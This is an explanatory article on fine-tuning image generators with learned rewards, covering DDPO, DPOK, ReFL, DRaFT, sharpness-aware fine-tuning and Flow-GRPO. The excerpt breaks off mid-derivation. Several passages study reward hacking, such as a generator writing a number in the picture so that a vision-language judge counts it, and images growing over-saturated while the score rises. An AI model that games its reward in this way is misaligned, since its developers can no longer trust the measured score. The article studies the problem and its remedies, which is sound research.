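# Fine-tuning image generators with learned image-quality rewards and groups of varied candidates

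## How image generators are built, scored and trained on rewards

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from an input, usually a text prompt such as "a photo of four giraffes" or, in restoration work, a damaged or low-resolution photograph. Developers train these models in two phases. During pre-training, the generator uses a huge, loosely filtered collection of images to learn what pictures look like and how captions relate to them. Post-training is much shorter and pushes the output towards images that people want. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that post-training goals like "more beautiful" or "better composed" are too vague to write down as a formula. Developers instead use a computable substitute called a reward, which is a number that a separate model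 or rule gives to each finished image.

One way to use such a number is to compare several images that the generator makes for the same input. Each image is called a candidate, and together they form a group. A reward model scores the candidates, and a training update makes the generator more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones.

### From noise to picture

Most current generators start from random noise and remove it in small steps. In flow matching, which recent models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use, training begins by blending a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in proportions set by a time $t$ between 0 and 1 (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*).

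$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=0$ the picture is clean and at $t=1$ only noise remains. The velocity, $v = \varepsilon - x_0$, is the direction from the picture $x_0$ to the noise $\varepsilon$. A neural network learns to predict $v$ from the blend of picture and noise, the time $t$ and the prompt, by minimising the squared error.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the velocity and moves a short distance against it until $t$ reaches 0. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default. A single large step would produce a blur with at most a rough layout, because many clean pictures are compatible with a very noisy blend, and the prediction with the smallest squared error points toward their average. Each step narrows the set of compatible pictures, so the layout settles before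 the fine texture.

Diffusion models, the older design, remove noise in much the same way as flow-matching models but sample differently. The network predicts the mean of a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws the next image at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around that mean. This adds new noise at every step, whereas a standard flow-matching sampler uses no randomness after the start. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, derives a deterministic flow that has the same distribution of images at every noise level as the random process. Flow-GRPO uses this equivalence in reverse to make a deterministic sampler random.

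The same prompt gives different pictures depending on the starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed. In tests on prompts with several objects, *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) reports that one seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 while another gave only 3. The good seed tended to place objects side by side with room for each, while the bad one often squeezed them into tiny areas or left them out. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) also found that the seed strongly affects both style and layout. A generator can therefore produce both good and bad candidates for one prompt without any change to its weights, and a reward can distinguish between them.

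### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy chooses actions and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) applied this to image generation in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is the image generator. At each step it receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the reward model scores the finished image.

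To make an image more likely, a training method needs the image's probability, but nobody can calculate exactly the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image. Splitting the process into denoising steps helps because each step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and spread, so its probability has a simple formula.

The drawback is that the basic method credits every step with the same final score. In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) argue that this makes the training signal less precise, because early steps set the image's global structure and later steps only refine it.

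### Where the scores come from

**Preference models.** The most common rewards for text-to-image training predict which of two images people will prefer. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and clicked the one they preferred. They used more than 500,000 of these choices to train PickScore, starting from CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. PickScore's score is essentially the inner product of the prompt and image vectors.

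The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it as follows, for a prompt $c$, a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. If two images have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of picking either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every image for a prompt would not change these probabilities. A preference score therefore has little meaning on its own and is best used to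 compare candidates for the same prompt.

PickScore agreed with users' choices on new prompts 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing (the accuracy measure gives half credit for some ties). Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman. However, the annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues and did not know what the prompt writers wanted, so the comparison somewhat favors the model.

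Preference models judge general appeal well but are much weaker at judging whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. Su and colleagues tested this by giving models one image with two captions, one right and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%. PickScore chose correctly 54.6% of the time when the captions put the same things in different arrangements, 50.6% on a test of spatial position and 52.8% on one of two counting tests. More preference data did not solve the problem. HPSv3, a newer model trained on over a million pairs, scored 66.9% on the arrangement test, while the vision-language model it was built from had scored 83.4%. Su and colleagues attribute the weakness to the form of the data, in which two images for one prompt usually differ in style as well as correctness, so a model can predict most choices from style alone.

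Preference models also reproduce human biases. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 100 face photographs along 40 labelled attributes, one at a time, and scored the 16,000 results. For four of the five preference models tested, including PickScore and HPSv3, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute. This bias probably comes from the human raters. In a companion study, 47 participants who believed they were ranking AI-generated faces ranked the more attractive of two real photographs higher, even when they were asked about image quality. Training can amplify such biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images against the preference models HPS and ImageReward turned pictures of varied people into pictures of White people.

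**Aesthetic predictors** rate an image without using the prompt, so they don't penalize a picture for showing the wrong subject. The best-known is the LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues used as a reward. It is a linear model on top of CLIP vectors, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. On Kirstain and colleagues' test, the predictor did no better than chance at predicting which image a user would choose.

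The predictor also favours a narrow range of art, so it is hard to defend as a general measure of beauty, even if it suits someone who wants pleasant street scenes. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on 81,444 artworks. Cityscapes had a median score of 5.97, compared with 4.94 for abstract paintings, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. The median was 7.09 for Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, and 5.51 for Picasso. They then looked for the origin of these preferences and found that the training ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

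**Full-reference and no-reference metrics.** Restoration, unlike free generation, has a correct answer. Researchers take a good photograph, degrade it, and compare the restored version with the original. A metric that makes this comparison is called full-reference. The classic example is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the average squared difference between pixels falls. PSNR registers every departure from the original but is a poor measure of how a picture looks. For example, sharply restored bricks that are one pixel out of place can score lower than a smooth blur.

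A no-reference metric scores an image without comparing it to a reference image. DeQA, which Liu, Liu and colleagues used to monitor their training, uses a language model to predict image quality. Such a metric can detect blur, noise and visible defects, but not whether a sharp, clean face belongs to the person in the original photograph.

**Vision-language judges.** A vision-language model takes in images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Black and colleagues asked one, LLaVA, to describe each candidate, and used the similarity between the description and the prompt as the reward. Details of the prompt therefore affect the reward only as far as LLaVA can make them out in the image. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This model reads content well, scoring 83.4% on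 the arrangement test, but it is worse than HPSv3 at predicting people's taste. It scored 56.6% on human choices between images, about ten points below HPSv3.

**Rule-based checks.** Some requests have answers that a program can verify. For prompts about number, Liu, Liu and colleagues ran an object detector over the image and gave the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{found}} - N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

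so three giraffes where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75. For lettering, a text reader transcribes the sign in the picture, and the reward falls with each character that would need correcting: "OPFN" for "OPEN" also earns 0.75. These rewards are precise and hard to argue with, as long as the detector or reader works properly. They ignore everything else, and an ugly picture with four recognisable giraffes gets full marks.

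### How a score changes the generator

The aim of training is to raise the average reward over prompts and random draws. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the generator's weights, written $\theta$, to achieve that. In this formula the steps count down, so that $x_{t-1}$ is the image one step cleaner than $x_t$ and $x_0$ is the finished picture:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big]$$

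For every step the sampler took, the method computes the change in weights that would make that step more likely, multiplies it by the final reward, and averages over many samples. This requires only the reward model's output, not its inner workings, so an object count works as well as a neural network.

Each step is a Gaussian draw, so training makes a step more likely by moving the predicted mean towards where the random noise carried the image. Most of that noise is unrelated to the reward. McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of the individual adjustments may even work against the reward, and improvement appears only when many of them add up. The method therefore needs many samples and a good way of deciding which ones to reinforce.

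Raw rewards are a poor guide here. If every candidate scores between 0.2 and 0.8, all of them get a push upwards, the bad ones included. What matters is whether a candidate did better than expected for its prompt. Older methods often train a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models, takes the average of the group instead. For $G$ candidates with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of candidate $i$ is

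$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, and the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.224. The advantages come out at about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps behind the two upper images more likely and those behind the two lower images less likely, with three times as much force at the extremes as in the middle. Had the scores been 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.8, the advantages would be identical, which suits preference scores well, since only their gaps carry meaning. If all four candidates scored the same, every numerator would be zero and the group would teach the generator nothing. (When scores are almost the same, dividing by a tiny standard deviation blows up trivial gaps, the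 problem behind Pref-GRPO.)

Sampling is the expensive part, so it pays to make several updates from one batch of images. After the first update, however, the weights no longer match the ones that produced the batch. The likelihood ratio corrects for this:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the current generator is 10% more likely to take that step than the generator that sampled it. (Strictly these are probability densities.) The correction becomes unreliable when the two drift far apart, and clipping removes the incentive to go there. With a limit $\epsilon$ of, say, 0.2, a step from the best candidate above earns credit for becoming more likely until its ratio reaches 1.2, and nothing beyond that. A step from the worst candidate earns credit for becoming less likely down to a ratio of 0.8. Liu, Liu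 and colleagues maximise the following quantity, averaged over all candidates and steps:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model, a frozen copy from before reward training began. For two Gaussian steps with the same spread, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so in practice the penalty grows as the generator's predicted velocities move away from the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Clipping also discourages change, but only the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting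 point. Clipping compares the generator with the copy that produced the latest batch, and because that copy changes during training, many small, clipped updates can still take the generator far from where it began.

### Reward hacking and the loss of variety

Every reward described so far leaves something out, and reinforcement learning optimises the reward as given. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. McAllister and colleagues explain that this happens easily because the data constantly correct every aspect of the image in pre-training but not in post-training, where any aspect the reward ignores can drift. For instance, training on a reward for legible text can make the rest of the picture worse. In an example from Su and colleagues, a generator trained with HPSv3 as the reward was asked for a flat vector logo on a white background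 and produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

The training reward cannot reveal the problem, because it rises even as the problem develops. Researchers therefore use held-out metrics, which are quality measures that play no part in training. Liu, Liu and colleagues tracked four of them, including DeQA and the LAION aesthetic score, on a separate set of prompts. If the reward rises while these metrics fall, something has gone wrong. Steady or rising held-out metrics are weaker evidence that training has gone well, because they often come from similar data and miss the same flaws as the reward. If PickScore training made every face prettier, for example, the HPS models would probably score the images higher too. Side-by-side judgements by people are a more direct check, though results from Mannering and colleagues' raters suggest that even those need care.

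A generator can also raise its reward by settling on one type of picture that scores well and producing it every time. Rewards that score one image at a time cannot register this, since four near-copies of a good picture earn the same average as four different pictures of equal merit. The thing to measure is within-input diversity: how much the images for a single prompt differ when only the random noise changes. The usual procedure is to generate several images, convert each into a vector $f$ with a vision model such as CLIP, and average the distance over all pairs:

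$$D = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(f_i, f_j)\big)$$

Identical images give zero. A related measure, the Vendi score, can be interpreted as the effective number of distinct images in a set. It is close to 1 when the images are copies and close to $G$ when they have nothing in common.

The diversity score depends on what the vectors encode. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* uses one set of features for style and another for composition, typically across four images per prompt. The distinction matters because a generator could easily keep its range of layouts while all its pictures drift towards the same palette. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful variety, since a group with one badly garbled image can score as more diverse than a group of four good ones.

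## Early training on aesthetic scores: DDPO and its contemporaries, 2023

In early attempts to train image generators on a reward, developers generated a large set of images, scored them, and ran ordinary denoising training on the results, giving high-scoring images more weight or discarding low-scoring ones. Black and colleagues call this reward-weighted regression. It needs few changes to existing training code, but the denoising loss is only loosely related to the probability the model assigns to an image, so weighting it by reward is a rough way to raise the average reward.

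Between April and October 2023, several teams published more direct methods. DDPO and DPOK used policy gradients, which need only the score of each finished image. ReFL and DRaFT used the gradient of the reward model, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the score.

### DDPO: training on the score alone

DDPO, or denoising diffusion policy optimization, is Black and colleagues' method, and it has two versions. DDPO-SF uses the plain policy gradient. "SF" stands for score function, a statistician's name for the gradient of a log-probability, which has nothing to do with the reward score. This version makes one update per batch of 256 images. DDPO-IS, for importance sampling, adds the likelihood ratio to allow several:

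$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

Black and colleagues split each batch into four parts and made one update per part. They clipped the ratio to within 0.0001 of 1, a much tighter limit than usual in reinforcement learning. DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF, probably because of the extra updates.

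Both versions of DDPO normalized rewards separately for each prompt, subtracting the running mean of that prompt's rewards from each new reward and dividing by their running standard deviation. A picture of a wolf was therefore compared with other pictures of wolves, and an easy prompt gained no advantage over a hard one. The group-relative advantage in GRPO serves the same purpose, but it compares images sampled at the same time, while DDPO compared each image with the prompt's history. With 256 images per round and 45 animal prompts, each prompt received fewer than six new images on average. With the 398 animals in another experiment, it received fewer than one, so nearly all comparisons were with earlier rounds. This scheme needs prompts that recur often. The running mean also lags behind an improving generator, so an image that is only average for the current generator can still count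 as above average.

The first tests used file size as the reward, because captions rarely mention it and a user can't request it in a prompt. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 for small JPEG files removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left. Training for large files added fine noise and sharp edges. With the LAION aesthetics predictor as the reward, naturalistic pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings. DDPO beat reward-weighted regression on all three tasks with the same number of scored images. However, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) report in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* that a bug in the code made the originally published aesthetic scores wrong. Their paper gives a score of 7.4 on the predictor's ten-point scale, which DDPO reached after 50,000 scored images when Black's team reran the experiment.

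For the vision-language reward, the prompts combined an animal with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing, but it improved on the prompt as it learned from easier ones. The gains also carried over to animals and activities outside the training set, such as a duck taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues suggest that cartoons of animals doing human things may be more common in the pre-training data, or that LLaVA, the model used to evaluate the pictures, may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, some of the rise in reward came from making pictures easier for LLaVA to recognise.

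The generator exploited LLaVA most clearly on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. It learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA read the lettering as the count, so the picture earned a high reward. Training to maximize file size also went wrong, and eventually produced pure noise. Black and colleagues did not try to prevent this. They looked through the saved versions of each generator and took their sample images from the last one before quality declined.

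### DPOK: a penalty for leaving the reference model

In the same month, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently published a similar policy-gradient method with a KL penalty. Ideally, the penalty would measure how far the distribution of finished images has moved from the reference model's. That distance is as impossible to compute as the probability of a finished image, but Fan and colleagues proved that the distances at the individual denoising steps add up to an upper bound:

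$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0|c)\big) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

The terms on the right are easy to compute, and if their sum stays small, the finished images must stay close to the reference model's. To save computation, DPOK omits the part of the exact gradient that accounts for how changing the weights alters the noisy images the sampler passes through.

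Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, a preference model. The prompt "Four roses" had produced pictures of whiskey because it is also the name of a whiskey brand. Training on this prompt produced flowers instead and raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12. To test the KL penalty, they trained with and without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Training with the penalty gave high ImageReward and aesthetic scores, while training without it produced some rabbits with over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. In a larger run on 104 captions, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43. That run had no comparison without the penalty, so the evidence for the penalty's effect comes mainly from the rabbit prompt.

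Black and colleagues trained DDPO without a KL penalty on DPOK's four test prompts and got higher scores than Fan and colleagues had reported, but the two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. On "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score did start to fall within 25,000 scored images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) later compared runs with and without the penalty at similar reward levels and found similar reward hacking in both, which suggests that the penalty mostly delays reward hacking. This makes sense, because the penalty applies to any move away from the reference model, whether the move improves the picture or exploits the reward.

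### ReFL and DRaFT: using the reward model's gradient

Most preference models are neural networks, so a developer can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, carries this information back into the generator:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c)$$

The right-hand factor describes how each pixel value affects the score, and the left-hand factor describes how each weight in the generator affects each pixel value. A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values, so a single image gives that many pieces of guidance, whereas a policy gradient gets one number per image. But the reward must be differentiable, meaning that small changes to the image produce calculable changes in the score, which rules out a count from an ordinary object detector.

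In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a preference model of the same name, trained on about 137,000 comparisons by paid annotators, and a fine-tuning method called Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL). To find out how early in sampling the reward becomes informative, they had the generator predict the finished image in one jump at each of 40 denoising steps and scored each prediction. All predictions scored poorly up to step 15, but after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the sampler to a random point in the last ten steps, jumps to the predicted image, and sends the reward's gradient back through that jump only.

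ReFL also continues ordinary denoising training on real images to limit overfitting to the reward. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of GRPO, describe a later method, DDRL, that builds on a similar idea by penalising a generator for giving real images a low probability. Human annotators preferred ReFL's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons on real users' prompts. The best indirect method, which filtered the training data, was preferred to the original in 55.2%, and reward-weighted training did worse than the original, at 39.5%.

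Clark and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), completes all 50 sampling steps, scores the finished image and can send the gradient back through the whole chain. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). With the LAION aesthetics predictor as the reward, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

Sending the gradient back through all the steps raised the average score on HPSv2, a preference model, from 0.270 to 0.303. Using only the last step raised it to 0.347, slightly above ReFL's 0.343. The full version did worse because gradients can grow enormously along a long chain. Xu and colleagues had found last-step training unstable, so the result may depend on details of the set-up. The best version, DRaFT-LV, reached 0.354 by adding fresh noise to each finished image and averaging the gradient over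 the noisy copies. A month later, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) introduced AlignProp, which sends the gradient back through a random number of steps, because using all of them made the model collapse.

Much of DRaFT's gain depended on the choice of reward. DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 score by 0.084 when it trained on HPSv2, but by only 0.018 when it trained on PickScore. Long training on the aesthetics predictor first improved the images and then made them nearly identical. Clark and colleagues tried randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units, but the images still converged. Rewarding differences between images increased variety but made the images overly stylised. To keep the generator from overfitting to HPSv2, Clark and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and early stopping. Shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which moves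 the generator partway back to the original model, worked better than either.

### Why a higher score can look worse

The human comparisons behind a preference model teach it to rank ordinary pictures, but hardly any of the compared pairs differ by a tiny, coordinated change to every pixel. Its response to such changes is therefore mostly an accident of training. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$,

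$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla_x r(x)\cdot\delta$$

and following the gradient gives the largest increase in score for a change of a given size. Because an image has so many pixel values, tiny effects can add up. Suppose that each of the 786,432 values changes by one brightness level out of 255, which a person would hardly notice, and that each change adds 0.000004 to the score. The total gain is about 3.1 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the altered image would then have a 96% predicted chance of beating its near-identical original.

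Adversarial examples are images with small changes that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) argues that reward hacking is the same phenomenon. In fine-tuning, though, the gradient changes the generator's weights, which all prompts share. A change that raises the score of only one image tends to cancel out over many images, while one that raises the score of most images, such as stronger colour or extra fine detail, can build up. The next batch of images already contains some of that change, and the gradient may push it further. Over many updates, an invisible change can become an obvious flaw, and by then the reward model is scoring images unlike those it was trained on.

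Clark and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a generator on prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the result a cat. The animals mostly kept their original shapes but took on the cat-like textures that the classifier relied on.

Another explanation, from *Explore or Converge?* (2026), is that reward hacking comes from using the same reward at every denoising step, even though early and late steps serve different purposes. Sharing one reward across steps may make the problem worse, but it can't be the whole cause, because the images still lost variety and realism when Clark and colleagues sent the gradient through only the last step.

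### Are policy gradients safer?

Policy gradients never use the reward model's gradient, so they might seem less prone to reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this hypothesis to an earlier paper that proposed reinforcement learning as a more robust alternative to ReFL and DRaFT. The hypothesis has some merit. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the sampler has generated, and random sampling is unlikely to produce a finely tuned pattern across hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Training is also slower, which gives developers more time to notice a problem and stop.

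With a random sampler and a differentiable reward, a policy gradient and a full reward gradient both estimate the direction that raises the average reward, but the policy gradient's estimate is noisier. If a flaw in the reward makes bad pictures score well, a policy gradient with enough samples will also train the generator to make them.

The experiments support this. DDPO produced the misspelled turtles using only LLaVA's scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a GRPO run on HPSv2 in which the images became badly over-saturated from about step 160 while the reward kept rising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also reports high-scoring images with many visible artifacts under a wide range of rewards. Policy gradients may be less prone to subtle pixel-level exploits, but a generator can easily produce lettering and strong colours by chance, and training can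 then reinforce them. A fairer test would compare methods on held-out metrics at the same level of training reward, since a method that raises the reward faster will look more prone to exploits after the same number of updates.

### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Kim and Sim's remedy keeps the reward gradient but calculates it at a different point. They start from the idea that a reward is least trustworthy where it is sharp, meaning that a small change to the image can make the score drop a long way. They measure sharpness as the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score within a small distance $\rho$:

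$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT, sharpness correlated negatively with two held-out metrics, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove it, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

Their method, RSA-FT, changes each update in three steps. It first shifts the generated image slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest. It then shifts the generator's weights in the same spirit:

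$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{x_0} r}{\|\nabla_{x_0} r\|}, \qquad \epsilon_\theta = -\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}$$

Finally, it calculates the gradient of $r\big(x_0(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)+\delta,\,c\big)$ and applies it to the original weights. If the score rises steadily over a wide region, the gradient at the shifted point is almost the same as at the original point. If the high score is a narrow spike, the shift moves the image off it, and the new gradient follows the surrounding slope. This does not require retraining the reward model.

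Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to several existing methods, all trained on HPSv2. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 benchmark's prompts, with PickScore and ImageReward as held-out metrics:

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
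| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone shows a sign of reward hacking, because HPSv2.1, the training reward, rose while PickScore fell below the untrained model's. Adding RSA-FT reversed the fall. It also raised HPSv2.1 in every case, and for AlignProp by far more than the original training had. A method that only prevented reward hacking would probably lower the training reward or leave it unchanged. RSA-FT therefore seems to make training more effective in general, which probably explains some of the gain on the held-out metrics.

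The benefit was smaller on a newer generator. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and RSA-FT brought it back to 22.41. All three metrics were trained on human preferences, so they may miss the same flaws. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, but they say it was too small to be conclusive. They left the use of RSA-FT with policy gradients to future work.

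### What replaced the 2023 methods

Policy-gradient training has since largely moved from DDPO's running averages to GRPO's groups. A group's average comes from a single round of sampling, so prompts no longer need to recur. Flow-GRPO brought this approach to flow-matching models. *GARDO* (2025) builds on GRPO because recent work had more success with it than with the earlier policy-gradient methods.

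## Comparing images within a group: Flow-GRPO

DDPO worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose sampler adds fresh noise at every step. The policy gradient can't work without this noise, and the standard sampler of a flow-matching generator adds none. Liu and colleagues solved this problem in May 2025 with Flow-GRPO, which makes the sampler random during training and compares the resulting images within groups.

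### Why a deterministic sampler gets in the way

A policy gradient changes the probability of the steps that the sampler took. In a deterministic sampler, the current noisy image and the predicted velocity determine the next image, so that image has probability 1 and every other image has probability 0. After even a tiny change to the weights, the network predicts a slightly different next image. The stored image then has probability 0, so the likelihood ratio is 0 whether or not the change helped. A developer could instead calculate the probability density of images under the deterministic flow, but this requires the divergence of the velocity field, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a large network.

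Deterministic sampling also limits exploration. Different seeds still give different pictures, but the sampler can continue from any given noisy image in only one way, so training cannot compare the scores of different continuations from the same image.

### A random sampler with the same distribution

Adding noise at each step without changing anything else would spoil the images, because the network learned to predict velocities for images with exactly the amount of noise that the time $t$ implies. The random sampler therefore needs a correction that cancels the spreading effect of the added noise.

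Let $p_t$ be the distribution of noisy images at time $t$, and let $s = 1-t$ be the time since generation began. The deterministic sampler moves each image at velocity $-v$, which changes the distribution as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = \nabla\cdot(v\,p)$$

A random sampler moves each image at some other velocity $g$ and adds noise of strength $\sigma_t$. The Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under drift and noise, gives

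$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = -\nabla\cdot(g\,p) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p$$

Because $\nabla^2 p = \nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\log p)$, the right-hand sides are equal if

$$g = -v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$$

The two samplers then produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, although individual images follow different paths. The added term pushes each image towards more probable regions, just strongly enough to offset the noise. Liu and colleagues derive the same result with a longer argument that uses the noising process and its time reversal.

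The generator never learned to predict $\nabla\log p_t$, but its velocity prediction is enough to calculate it. For a known clean picture $x_0$, the noisy image $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $(1-t)x_0$ and standard deviation $t$, so the gradient of its log-density is $-\varepsilon/t$. Averaging over all the clean pictures compatible with $x_t$ gives $-\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t]/t$. And since $v = \varepsilon - x_0$, the combination $x_t + (1-t)v$ equals $\varepsilon$ exactly. The network predicts the average velocity, so

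$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)}{t}$$

Substituting this into $g$ and taking steps of size $h$ gives the sampler that Flow-GRPO uses in training:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Everything before the last term is the mean of a Gaussian, and $\sigma_t\sqrt{h}$ is its standard deviation, so the probability of each step is easy to calculate, as in DDPO. Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero brings back the deterministic sampler.

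Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is a constant noise level. With $a = 0.7$ and ten equal steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.66 at $t = 0.9$, 0.22 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.07 at $t = 0.1$. Most of the randomness therefore comes early, while the layout is still open. (The formula is infinite at $t = 1$, so a program has to cap it for the first step.)

The KL penalty also becomes simple, because the trained generator and the reference model differ at each step only in their predicted velocities:

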